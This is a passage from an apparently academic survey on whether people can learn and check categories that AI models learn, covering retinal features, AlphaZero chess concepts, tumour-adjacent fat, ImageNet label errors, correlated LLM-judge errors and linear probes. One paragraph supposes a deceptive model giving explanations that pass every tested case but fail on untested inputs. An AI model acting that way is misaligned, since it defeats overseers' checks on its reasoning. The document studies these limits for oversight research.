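Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with Biederman and Shiffrar's study of sexing day-old chicks, a skill that was thought to take long experience, in which novices soon did as well as professionals after learning one simple distinguishing feature. In both cases, finding the rule may be the hard part, and applying it fairly easy. The two radiologists in Yune and colleagues' study of hand X-rays had labelled examples and heat maps but no rule, and they did not improve.

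It is less certain that the rule did the teaching here. When people choose between one man's picture and one woman's, the share of correct answers has the same meaning as an AUROC. If a feature follows a bell curve in each sex, with equal spread and an effect size of $d$, then someone who measures it exactly and always picks the higher value will be right with probability

$$\Phi\big(d/\sqrt{2}\big).$$

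The strongest of the five features, the number of junctions, had an effect size of 0.30 in the 400 photographs, which corresponds to an accuracy of 58%. All five together would give about 65% if they were independent, but they probably are not, because a longer network of vessels tends to have more branches and junctions. People judging by eye still reached 66%. The photographs in the teaching experiment may have been easier than the 400, or the participants may have learned something from the practice pairs that the presentation did not mention. Nobody practised without the presentation, so the study cannot separate the effect of practice from that of the presentation.

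The study also leaves open whether the network itself responds to the five features. The measurements showed only that men's and women's retinas differ in these ways. Yamashita and colleagues had already found differences without a network, by comparing about 40 measurements chosen from clinical knowledge, and a combination of them classified sex with 77.9% accuracy. Delavari and colleagues object that AI may not use those features, but the same could be true of their own five.

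They also scored people's answers against the patients' sex rather than comparing them with the network's answers. They note that people ended up about as accurate as the network. This fits the idea that the participants had learned everything the network had, but does not establish it, because two observers who are each right 66% of the time can be right about different retinas. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on only 55% of pairs.

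The same group has since applied the first half of this method to diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained two networks to predict sex from photographs of affected eyes, using men and women matched for age, ethnicity, severity of disease and long-term blood sugar. The networks reached AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The heat maps mostly highlighted the macula, the central part of the retina, in women's eyes, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men's eyes. The researchers suggest that women with the disease may be more prone to swelling of the macula and men to the growth of abnormal vessels.

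This time, Delavari and colleagues did not measure the proposed differences in a separate set of photographs or teach them to anyone. In the earlier study, only five of the 14 hypotheses held up under such checks. The new hypothesis also goes further beyond the evidence, because it uses where a network responds to predict which complications patients will develop. The researchers themselves say it needs validation.

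### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The people in the retinal study learned features that have ordinary descriptions, such as longer vessels. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach concepts that nobody had a description for (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). They represented each concept as a direction $v$ in one layer of AlphaZero's network.

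AlphaZero chooses moves by combining its network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the line of play that the search preferred and a worse line that it had also considered. Let $z_t^{+}$ be the representation of the position $t$ moves into the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ the representation at the same point in the worse line. They then solved

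$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^{+} \ge v^\top z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T.$$

The condition requires the concept to be at least as present at every step of the preferred line as at the same step of the worse one. When the point of a plan is to avoid something, the researchers reverse the inequality. As in a sparse autoencoder, the term $\|v\|_1$ pushes most entries of $v$ to zero. A vector of zeros would satisfy the conditions as written, so a working version has to require some minimum difference. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck on a solution that is only better than its near neighbours. The researchers also added other worse lines that branch off at different depths. Each one adds conditions, making it less likely that a meaningless direction satisfies them all.

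*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, includes a check on concepts that people had already labelled. For a standard collection of puzzles grouped by strategic theme, the conditions held on about 92% of test examples. Pushing AlphaZero's representation along one of these directions also improved its play on the matching puzzles, so the directions can affect its moves.

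Most directions found in this way are of little use for teaching, because some hold only for a single position and others correspond to ideas that players already have. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had shown that many human chess concepts can be read from the program's network, even though it was never trained on human games. Schut and colleagues therefore started from positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one considerably stronger than the other, chose different moves. They then filtered the resulting directions twice.

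The researchers first filtered the concepts for teachability. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the positions that exemplify the concept. They trained the student to imitate the final version's moves on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A concept counted as teachable if the student learned to play the unseen positions better.

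The second filter was for *novelty*. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through its network, and the same number from grandmasters' games. From each set of representations they extracted a list of basic directions, $u_i^{a}$ for AlphaZero's games and $u_i^{h}$ for human games. They then measured how well the first $k$ directions in each list could reconstruct the concept:

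$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\|^2.$$

A positive value means that the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstruct the concept better. The researchers kept a concept only if the value was positive for every $k$ they tried. The test compares what people play with what AlphaZero plays, so an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to use could be counted as new.

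The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates and the novelty filter 27.1% of the remainder, which leaves about 18 in every thousand.

The four grandmasters first tried to find the best move in puzzles covering three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. Then they studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The grandmasters never saw a name or description of any concept.

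| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 51 afterwards. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the sample is so small. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. Eight rises, three ties and two falls can add up to a gain of 11 puzzles only if the results vary enough across concepts to give a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is then less than three standard errors above zero, which is decent evidence of an improvement but much weaker than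 it would be with the published standard error.

The article describes no control group of grandmasters who attempted the second set of puzzles without having seen AlphaZero's lines for the first, or after studying lines for unrelated concepts. The researchers did make the second kind of comparison with a network as the student. Training on a concept's own positions helped the network more than training on random ones, but it also improved play on random positions, so part of the gain was general.

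The grandmasters' gain may also have been partly general, because a player who has seen a dozen surprising solutions may simply start to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level search for non-obvious moves anyway. Their reply is plausible but not a full answer, because the grandmaster who solved none of the first 12 puzzles was presumably already searching for such moves.

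One concept illustrates what the grandmasters were learning. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop, which tempts the opponent to push a pawn, and then withdraws the bishop to the square the grandmaster had originally chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the opponent's king, which makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile several moves later. In another puzzle, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn advance in front of AlphaZero's own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards. The researchers roughly describe the concept as exploiting small weaknesses to improve the placing of the pieces, but admit that it is not clear exactly what the examples have in common.

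### Tumour cells next to fat

In colorectal cancer, pathologists can now use a microscope to score a feature that was first identified as a cluster of image patches. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happened. Wulczyn and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' survival from images of stained tumour tissue, then sorted small patches of the images into clusters. One cluster, associated with poor survival, mostly showed tumour cells close to fat, and it became known as the tumour-adipose feature. The team published 50 patches for practice and 200 for assessment, half of them from the cluster. L'Imperio and colleagues then gave pathologists example images to learn from. The pathologists could recognise the feature reliably, and their scores were associated with patients'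 survival.

Reitsam's group had independently found a similar feature by looking at slides. They call it SARIFA, short for *stroma areactive invasion front areas*. A tumour has this feature if, at its advancing edge, a tumour gland or a group of more than five tumour cells directly touches fat cells, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between. It is also associated with poor survival.

Reitsam and colleagues re-examined the published patches to see how much the two features overlap. All 25 of the patches closest to the centre of the network's cluster showed direct contact between tumour and fat. Contact was less common across the whole cluster, appearing in 16 of 25 randomly sampled patches and 76 of 125 patches in the practice and assessment sets. None of the 125 patches from outside the cluster showed it.

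Two teams arrived at similar features by different routes, which is encouraging. If the category were an accident of the network's training data, pathologists would be unlikely to have found nearly the same one without the network. But the mismatches show that the cluster is broader than the human feature and broader than its name suggests. In some patches, inflammation or connective tissue separated the tumour from the fat. Others showed mucus from the tumour next to the fat, without living tumour cells. Some showed only inflammatory cells or clumps of nerve cells within the fat, which can look like cancer. A pathologist looking for "tumour near fat" would leave out these last patches if they recognised the cells correctly, but the network grouped them with the rest.

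The two features can also be compared by patient survival. Among 138 patients whose colorectal cancers lacked SARIFA, about 45 had tumours with the tumour-adipose feature, and their survival was not significantly worse than that of the others. Reitsam and colleagues take this to suggest that direct contact may be what matters for survival, but with so few patients in the smaller group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Two human reviewers decided which tumours had the feature, so the result applies to the pathologists' version of the category and may not hold for the network's.

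### Have they learned the model's category?

From the tumour patches, we can calculate how well someone could do by learning a correlate of the category instead. Suppose a pathologist knew only SARIFA and used it to guess which of the 250 practice and assessment patches came from the network's cluster. They would be right about all 125 patches from outside the cluster and 76 of the 125 from inside it, or 80% overall. They would make no mistakes on the 25 patches closest to the cluster's centre. Teachers naturally choose clear examples, which may be the ones where a correlate is hardest to tell apart from the real category.

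One reply is to score people on cases where the correlate and the category give different answers. If both are yes-or-no questions, someone who has learned only the correlate will get all of these cases wrong, while someone who has learned the category will get them right. In the retinal study, researchers could use photographs that the network had misclassified. If the trained ophthalmologists made the same mistakes, they would probably be using much the same information as the network. If they correctly identified the sex in most of these photographs, they would have learned something useful about retinas, but not the network's category.

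The chess study would benefit from a similar test that mixes in puzzles where the natural move is best. A grandmaster who had merely begun to prefer strange moves would do worse on these puzzles than before, while one who had learned when AlphaZero's ideas apply would not.

Such tests can only rule out correlates that someone has thought of. In the tumour study, a second team happened to have defined a rival feature precisely enough to compare. Most categories have no such rival feature available. People may agree with the model on every test case while relying on a different property, because the two properties always occur together in that collection.

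The improvement of all four grandmasters is also weak evidence of how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because Schut and colleagues had already discarded 97.6% of the candidates by testing whether another network could learn them. Not all of the discarded concepts were necessarily too difficult. The researchers attribute the figure to the rule that the student network must rarely agree with AlphaZero at the start, so some concepts may have dropped out because earlier versions of the program already knew them. People may also be unable to learn some concepts that a network can, or the reverse. Still, the filter removed concepts that could not be taught even to a network of the same design, and these are likely to include some of the hardest for people.

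The selection in the retinal study was less obvious. Its hypotheses could only describe features that people noticed in the altered photographs and that software could measure. Earlier studies had identified the macula as a possible source of sex differences, but the team did not notice any there in these images, so they did not pursue it. Their network was also weak. A network that Poplin and colleagues trained on about 1.8 million photographs reached an AUROC of 0.97, and people who score 66% after a lesson are missing most of what allows a network to do that.

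People can also perform better without sharing the model's concept. The 2023 version of the AlphaZero study describes a grandmaster who found the program's move in a first-round puzzle but missed the queen manoeuvre and slow pawn advance that were part of its plan. The answer counted as correct even though the grandmaster had understood only part of the idea. In a later puzzle for the same concept, the grandmaster considered AlphaZero's move and rejected it. Scores can also be too low. Schut and colleagues observed that, after the lessons, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another.

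A move is therefore rather indirect evidence of whether a player recognises the concept. The prediction test that Kim and colleagues describe would ask grandmasters to sort new positions by whether they exemplify the concept. The researchers already have the answers, because they can check mathematically whether a position meets the conditions that define the concept. The test would be harder than finding a good move, and a player might fail it and still play better chess. That would not matter to someone who only wants to improve at chess, but an overseer needs to know when the model will apply the category, including in positions where it leads to a bad move.

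Kim and colleagues would like models to do more of the teaching, for instance by setting quizzes that expose gaps in a person's understanding or introducing a new word for a concept. They accept that this depends on a cooperative model and may be the wrong tool if a model is trying to deceive. Comparing people's predictions with the model's actual outputs offers some protection, because a false explanation should lead to wrong predictions. But a model could give an explanation that works for every kind of case in the test and fails on inputs that nobody thought to include.

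## What is a human label worth when the labellers cannot tell the cases apart?

In most datasets, the labels come from people who looked at each input and decided what it was, with no independent record, such as a patient file, to check against. Each label is only as reliable as the labeller's ability to tell the cases apart. When researchers can't check that ability directly, they often measure whether labellers agree with one another instead, which can be badly misleading.

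*Reliability* is the degree to which labellers give the same label to the same case. *Label validity* is the degree to which a label records the property the dataset's designers intended. Labels can be reliable without being valid, because people can agree on the wrong answer.

How much labelling errors matter depends on whether the labellers make the same ones. If five labellers are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote will be right 94% of the time. But if all five make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 80% of the time, and adding another 500 labellers like them would not improve it.

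### Wild animals in ImageNet

ImageNet-1k is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have used since 2012 to train and compare image-recognition models. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes how it got its labels. Software collected pictures from the web and provisionally labelled them from the accompanying text. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then saw each picture with its proposed label, a definition and a link to Wikipedia. They only had to confirm that the object was there, without seeing any alternative labels.

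This works well for bananas but badly for the black-footed ferret, an endangered animal that most people have never seen and that resembles a pet ferret. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) recruited 20 specialists to check the 13,450 images in the 269 wild animal classes of the validation set, the 50,000 images that researchers use to score models. They found that 12.3% of the wildlife images had the wrong label. The rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles, and in five classes more than 90% of the labels were wrong. Of the 50 images labelled "black-footed ferret", only one or two showed that species, and almost all the others showed domestic ferrets indoors.

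Many of these errors have causes that would mislead any non-specialist in the same way. The "goldfinch" class refers to a European species, but most of its pictures show the American goldfinch. The kit fox is a species, but "kit" also means a young fox, and 92% of the "kit fox" pictures show young foxes of other species. About half of the "leaf beetles" are other insects, mostly beetles sitting on leaves. A second worker who read the same words would probably have made the same mistakes. Luccioni and Rolnick therefore reject the idea that the errors are random noise.

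The specialists' agreement with each other averaged 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This again measures only reliability. A better reason to trust the specialists is that they know which features separate the species and can say when a picture doesn't show them. The two who re-identified the birds could name the species in 86.8% of the pictures.

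Expertise doesn't settle every case, though. One specialist would not call a katydid a cricket, but noted that people in Britain call the same insect a bush-cricket. Whether "cricket" is a valid label depends on what the designers meant by the word, which they never specified.

### How expert labels changed the models' scores

Kisel and colleagues asked an expert to relabel four classes from the weasel family. The original labels were correct for 68% of the minks, 44% of the weasels, 32% of the polecats and 2% of the black-footed ferrets. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the same group scored models on 159 of these pictures and renamed the black-footed ferret class "domestic ferret" to fit what it contained. Even with the new name, the original labels were wrong for 47 of them.

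The table compares four of the models. EVA-02 and EfficientNet-L2 learned from ImageNet's training labels. SigLIP 2 learned mainly from captioned pictures, and GPT-4o is a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Score on original labels | Score on expert labels | Right on the 47 mislabelled pictures | Repeated the wrong label |
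|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-L2 | 75.5% | 80.5% | 26 | 18 |
| EVA-02 | 73.6% | 80.5% | 27 | 16 |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | 67.9% | 91.8% | 42 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 64.2% | 84.3% | 35 | 3 |

The expert's labels reversed the ranking. GPT-4o went from nine points behind EVA-02 to four points ahead, though that lead is only six pictures. SigLIP 2 leads EVA-02 by 18 pictures, which is harder to attribute to chance. The training labels contain the same confusions as the validation labels, so the two models that learned from them had learned some of the labellers' mistakes and were marked correct for repeating them.

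These results depend on a single expert. The 2026 study also notes that people often recognise polecats by their surroundings rather than their features. If the expert relied partly on whether the animal was in a wood or a living room, a model could agree with the expert by using the same cue.

The same effect is much smaller across the whole validation set. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 images and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. The new labels raised the score of GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, by 5.1 points and that of EVA-02 by 0.05. Part of the gain comes from more lenient marking, because a third of the images now have several acceptable labels and a model need only give one. The seven annotators were trained but were not wildlife specialists, and they relied on online sources to tell species apart, so their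 corrections to the wildlife classes may repeat some of the original mistakes.

Relabelling projects also disagree with one another. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares this project with an earlier one by Beyer and colleagues. The two agree for 86% of images on whether the original label was right, largely because most of the labels are fine and easy to agree on. One project rejects 11.1% of the original labels and the other 15.7%. These figures imply that both projects reject about 6% of the labels and disagree about another 14%.

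### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

Statisticians have known since the 1970s how to estimate labellers' accuracy from their answers alone, provided that their errors are independent. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on patient records, where several observers may record the same fact and nobody knows the true value. In their model, each observer $j$ has a separate probability $e^{(j)}_{k,l}$ of answering $l$ when the truth is $k$. If $\pi_k$ is how common $k$ is, and observer $j$ answered $l_j$, then

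$$P(\text{truth} = k \mid \text{answers}) \propto \pi_k \prod_j e^{(j)}_{k,\,l_j}.$$

The procedure starts with a rough guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote. It estimates each observer's error rates from that guess, then uses those rates to revise the probability that each answer is right, giving more weight to observers who seem more accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing much. The procedure multiplies the observers' probabilities together, which is justified only if their errors are independent given the right answer.

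A simple case shows why this can work. Three labellers sort cases into two equally common classes, which we can code as $+1$ and $-1$. Their errors are independent and equally likely in both directions. For each labeller, let

$$a_i = 2 \times \text{accuracy}_i - 1,$$

so that $a_i$ is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. The labellers' answers are related only through the truth, so the correlation between any two of them is $c_{ij} = a_i a_j$. It follows that

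$$a_1^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}.$$

If the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, the values of $a$ are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, and the correlations are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.36. Someone who saw only the labels could calculate these correlations and obtain $a_1^2 = 0.48 \times 0.48 / 0.36 = 0.64$. If we assume that the labellers are better than chance, $a_1$ is 0.8, which corresponds to the accuracy of 0.9. Without that assumption, $a_1$ could also be $-0.8$, because three people who are usually wrong can produce the same correlations as three who are usually right.

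*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two tests are enough to estimate the error rates of both if they are applied to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. Two tests have four possible combinations of results, so each population supplies three independent proportions, or six in all. There are also six unknowns, which are the false-positive and false-negative rates of each test and the share of people with the disease in each population. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the method's assumptions: the disease must differ in prevalence between the populations, each test must perform equally well in both populations, and the two tests' results must be independent given whether the animal is infected.

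Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a study at a sanatorium. They estimated that the standard test missed 3.4% of cases and the new one 3.1%. Among 362 patients from the sanatorium study whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, the standard test had missed 3.0% and the new one 3.3%. The estimates matched these figures well, but the comparison covers only missed cases, not false alarms. It also required a culture, which detects the bacteria themselves rather than the skin's reaction.

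### When labellers make the same mistakes

Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases, e.g. X-ray versus blood test". Two people looking at the same photograph do not have unrelated bases. Suppose that all three labellers give the same wrong answer on 20% of cases and are independently 90% accurate on the rest. Any two of them now have a correlation of

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.8^2 = 0.712.$$

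The formula gives $a_1 = \sqrt{0.712} \approx 0.84$, an accuracy of about 92%. The labellers' true accuracy is $0.8 \times 0.9$, or 72%.

The table applies the formula to this example and some variations. In each, an "affected" labeller has trouble with the same fifth of the cases and is 90% accurate on the rest.

| Labellers | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three affected, who guess separately on the hard fifth | 82% each | 86% each |
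| Three affected, who all give the same wrong answer on it | 72% each | 92% each |
| Two affected, who give the same wrong answer, and one independent | 72%, 72% and 90% | 92%, 92% and 71% |
| One affected, who is always wrong on it, and two independent | 72%, 90% and 90% | 72%, 90% and 90% |

If people guess when they can't see a difference, the harm to the estimate is limited, because their guesses conflict, the correlations fall, and the low reliability is a warning. The estimate goes badly wrong when people who can't see the difference also share a default answer. For example, if the screen proposes "black-footed ferret" and the animal is plainly a ferret, people who can't tell one kind of ferret from another will say yes rather than answer at random. Similar eyesight, a common vocabulary and the same leading question all push them towards the same answer.

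More sophisticated statistics can't fix this with the labels alone. If the special 20% of cases are very easy and all three labellers are always right on them, each labeller's true accuracy is 92%. But the pattern of agreement and disagreement is exactly the same as when they are all wrong on those cases. The two situations would still produce identical patterns with a hundred labellers.

Researchers who evaluate medical tests have developed models that allow for dependence between tests. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that tests often depend on one another because they measure the same substance or because mild disease is hard for all of them to detect. To use these models, an analyst has to know which tests are dependent, and should ideally decide this in advance, based on how the tests work. This is feasible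 for two blood tests, but for a category that people cannot see, the analyst would have to know which cases mislead everyone.

### What disagreement with the labels could mean

Shared mistakes also distort the scores of models. In the example where everyone is wrong on the same fifth of cases, a perfect model would agree with any one labeller on 72% of cases and with the majority on 78%. Another person who is also wrong on that fifth would score 86% and 90%, so a developer choosing by score would pick the person over the perfect model. Treating the model as an additional labeller doesn't help either. In the third row of the table, the independent labeller is the best of the three but receives the lowest estimate, because the other two appear to confirm each other.

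Hui and Walter mention a real case in which researchers compared a computer's diagnoses with a physician's and counted every difference as the computer's error. When a model's output differs from a label, the model may indeed be wrong, but the two may also be answers to slightly different questions, as when a picture contains two objects or people define "cricket" in two ways.

Guo measured how often each explanation applies when all models fail on the same image. For 1,892 of ImageNet's validation images, none of the 66 classifiers he compared predicted the given label. Among those for which the relabelling was conclusive, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% had a correct label and showed one object. So when no model predicts an image's label, the label is more likely than not to be wrong,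 at least in this dataset.

The models' answer could still be wrong. The 66 classifiers all learned from ImageNet's labels, so their answers are far from independent. Establishing which labels were wrong also required people, who could do it because they could recognise most of the objects.

The 2026 study by Kisel and colleagues shows how uncertain such human verdicts can be. Annotators re-examined 2,972 images on which their own relabelling had contradicted the original label, this time seeing four unattributed answers for each image, including GPT-4o's. In about half of the cases they accepted GPT-4o's answer, either alone or together with their own. For images with a single label, they completely dropped their earlier correction about half the time. Trained annotators evidently make many mistakes on difficult images. But some may have changed their minds because they were shown a plausible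 answer, in which case their second verdict is not independent of the model.

When researchers train on labels with shared errors, a probe may find the labellers' version of a category, and a model may copy their mistakes, as EVA-02 did with the ferrets.

### Other instruments and the option not to answer

Volkov and colleagues relabelled an ImageNet picture of a snake that had been labelled a Saharan horned viper. To non-experts, the snake looks almost identical to a sidewinder, a rattlesnake from the deserts of North America. The annotators searched for other copies of the photograph and changed the label to sidewinder after tracing it to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The photographer's location is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on how the snake looks to an annotator. It is slightly indirect, though, because the biologist could have taken the photograph elsewhere.

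The last row of the table shows how such evidence could make the statistical method work. One person with a blind spot does no harm if the three sources' errors are unrelated to one another. Two people and one good instrument are not enough, because two people who share a blind spot outvote the instrument. For animals, the other two sources might be a genetic test and a record of where the picture was taken.

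Volkov and colleagues cite earlier work on closely related categories, in which a single expert label was better than the average of ten labels from crowd workers. But an expert's label helps only if the expert can tell the categories apart. In the study of hand X-rays by Yune and colleagues, an experienced radiologist did little better than chance, so adding more radiologists would not have helped.

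Letting people decline to answer is cheaper. If the three labellers in the example left out the 20% of cases that mislead them, the formula would correctly put their accuracy on the rest at 90%. The expert on the weasel family marked 30% of the "mink" pictures as ambiguous, often because the animal was too far away or its distinctive features were hidden. Mechanical Turk workers with the same option might have used it less, because people decline only when they realise they can't tell. Someone who doesn't know there are two similar kinds of ferret has no reason to hesitate. Letting people decline also leaves the hard cases unlabelled, and an overseer may most need to know what a model is doing in those cases.

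### Are AI labellers independent?

Developers increasingly use language models as *judges* to label data or grade other models' answers. These judges don't get tired or depend on human eyesight, but they learn largely from human writing, and often from much the same text as one another. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that their errors overlap heavily.

A common way to express the overlap is the number of independent judges that a panel is worth. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, this is

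$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of $\bar\rho = 0.39$ among nine language models, which makes the panel equivalent to about $n_{\text{eff}} = 2.2$ independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Adding more judges at the same average correlation can't raise $n_{\text{eff}}$ above $1/\bar\rho$, or about 2.6.

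*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten other judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The paper's hypothesis was that errors would be more strongly correlated within a family of models than between families, but neither model family nor prompt style explained most of the overlap. Choosing judges from different companies is therefore not enough to make them independent.

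These studies have their own weakness, because they count a judge as wrong when it differs from a reference label. If some of the 51 items had bad labels, nine correct judges would look like nine judges sharing an error. Guo's figure of 61% for ImageNet shows this is a serious possibility, although the rate for text could be quite different. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has a similar ambiguity. It finds that two kinds of AI judge agree with each other more than with the human labels. The paper lists several possible reasons, including shared training, overly literal reading, conventions that nobody had told the judges about, and disagreement among the human raters, and reports that its data cannot separate them.

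An expert supplied the reference labels for the wildlife pictures. Kisel and colleagues tested four general-purpose models that accept images, including GPT-4o, on 28 polecats. GPT-4o identified five, another model identified one, and the other two identified none. GPT-4o and one of the other models recognised every domestic ferret, so they probably mistook many of the polecats for ferrets, as ordinary people do. Three of the four models were built on language models from the Qwen family, so a panel of judges with different names can easily have a common source.

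AI judges can still be useful because some of their mistakes differ from those of the original labellers. GPT-4o rarely repeated ImageNet's wrong labels for the weasel family. But Guo also used two AI judges to look for label errors in ImageNet-A, a set of images chosen because an earlier model had failed on them. The judges found errors in 4% of the images, while a person who labelled a sample without seeing the existing labels found errors in 10% of it.

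Overlapping errors also affect which models look good. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes model judges that mark an answer as correct when it matches their own wrong answer. This inflates the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company. It also lowers the scores of stronger models, because the judge marks them down when they are right and it is wrong. For categories that people cannot apply, the model under test may well be better than the judge.

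*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) works out every set of accuracies that is logically consistent with the judges' answers, without assuming that their errors are independent. This kind of reasoning gives a very wide range for the three labellers who share a blind spot. Any two of them disagree on 14.4% of cases, and exactly one is right in each of those cases. On the other 85.6%, both could be right or both could be wrong. Their average accuracy could therefore be anything from about 7% to 93%, and the 92% estimate that assumes independence is near the top of that range.

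## What does a probe show about a learned category?

A successful probe shows that a property is readable from a model's representation, but not that the model uses the property. The property may also belong to the labellers' version of the category rather than the model's.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model represents the truth of simple statements. They collect several hundred, such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and label each one 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. They run the statements through the model and save the representation $h$ that each one produces in a particular layer, usually at the last word or the full stop. Then they fit

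$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the statement is true. The vector $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, $b$ is an offset, and $\sigma$ squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. If $h = (2, 1)$, $w = (1.5, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$, the score is 1.5 and $p$ is about 0.82.

A computer searches for the values of $w$ and $b$ that minimise

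$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i)\,\big],$$

where $y_i$ is the label of statement $i$. Confident mistakes add the most to this sum. The language model itself does not change.

Finally, the researchers test the probe on statements they did not use to fit it. A representation may contain thousands of numbers, and a linear probe with more weights than examples can almost always fit any set of labels, even random ones. The probe's score on new statements is therefore much more informative than its score on the statements used to fit it.

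The fitted $w$ is a direction in the representation, and $p$ rises fastest when $h$ moves along it. This is what researchers mean by a "truth direction".

### Concept activation vectors

A *concept activation vector* is a direction of the same kind, which researchers use to ask whether a concept affects a model's output. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced the method, mainly for image classifiers. Take an example from the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), where the question is whether a network's score for "doctor" depends on whether the person in the picture is a woman. The researcher collects pictures of women and a set of other pictures, and trains a linear classifier to separate their representations in one layer. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the women. The next step is to calculate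 how fast the "doctor" score would change if the representation of a picture $x$ moved along $v$:

$$S(x) = \nabla_h f_{\text{doctor}}(h(x)) \cdot v.$$

*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a study of deliberate attacks on such methods, describes a version that averages $S(x)$ over all the pictures the network classifies as doctors. It then uses a statistical test to compare this average with the result for random images.

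The method adds some evidence about the direction's role, because it measures whether the output responds to it. But the direction gets its name from the pictures. If most of the pictures of women show them indoors, $v$ may partly be a direction for indoor scenes. Examples are enough to define a concept without a name, but somebody has to be able to choose them.

### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

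A probe is itself a small model, and may learn a task that the larger model never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. Their probes for ELMo, an early language model, assign each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

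The table gives their results for two of ELMo's layers and for an untrained network with random weights. The control accuracies in the last two rows are calculated from the published selectivity.

| Representation | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
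| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

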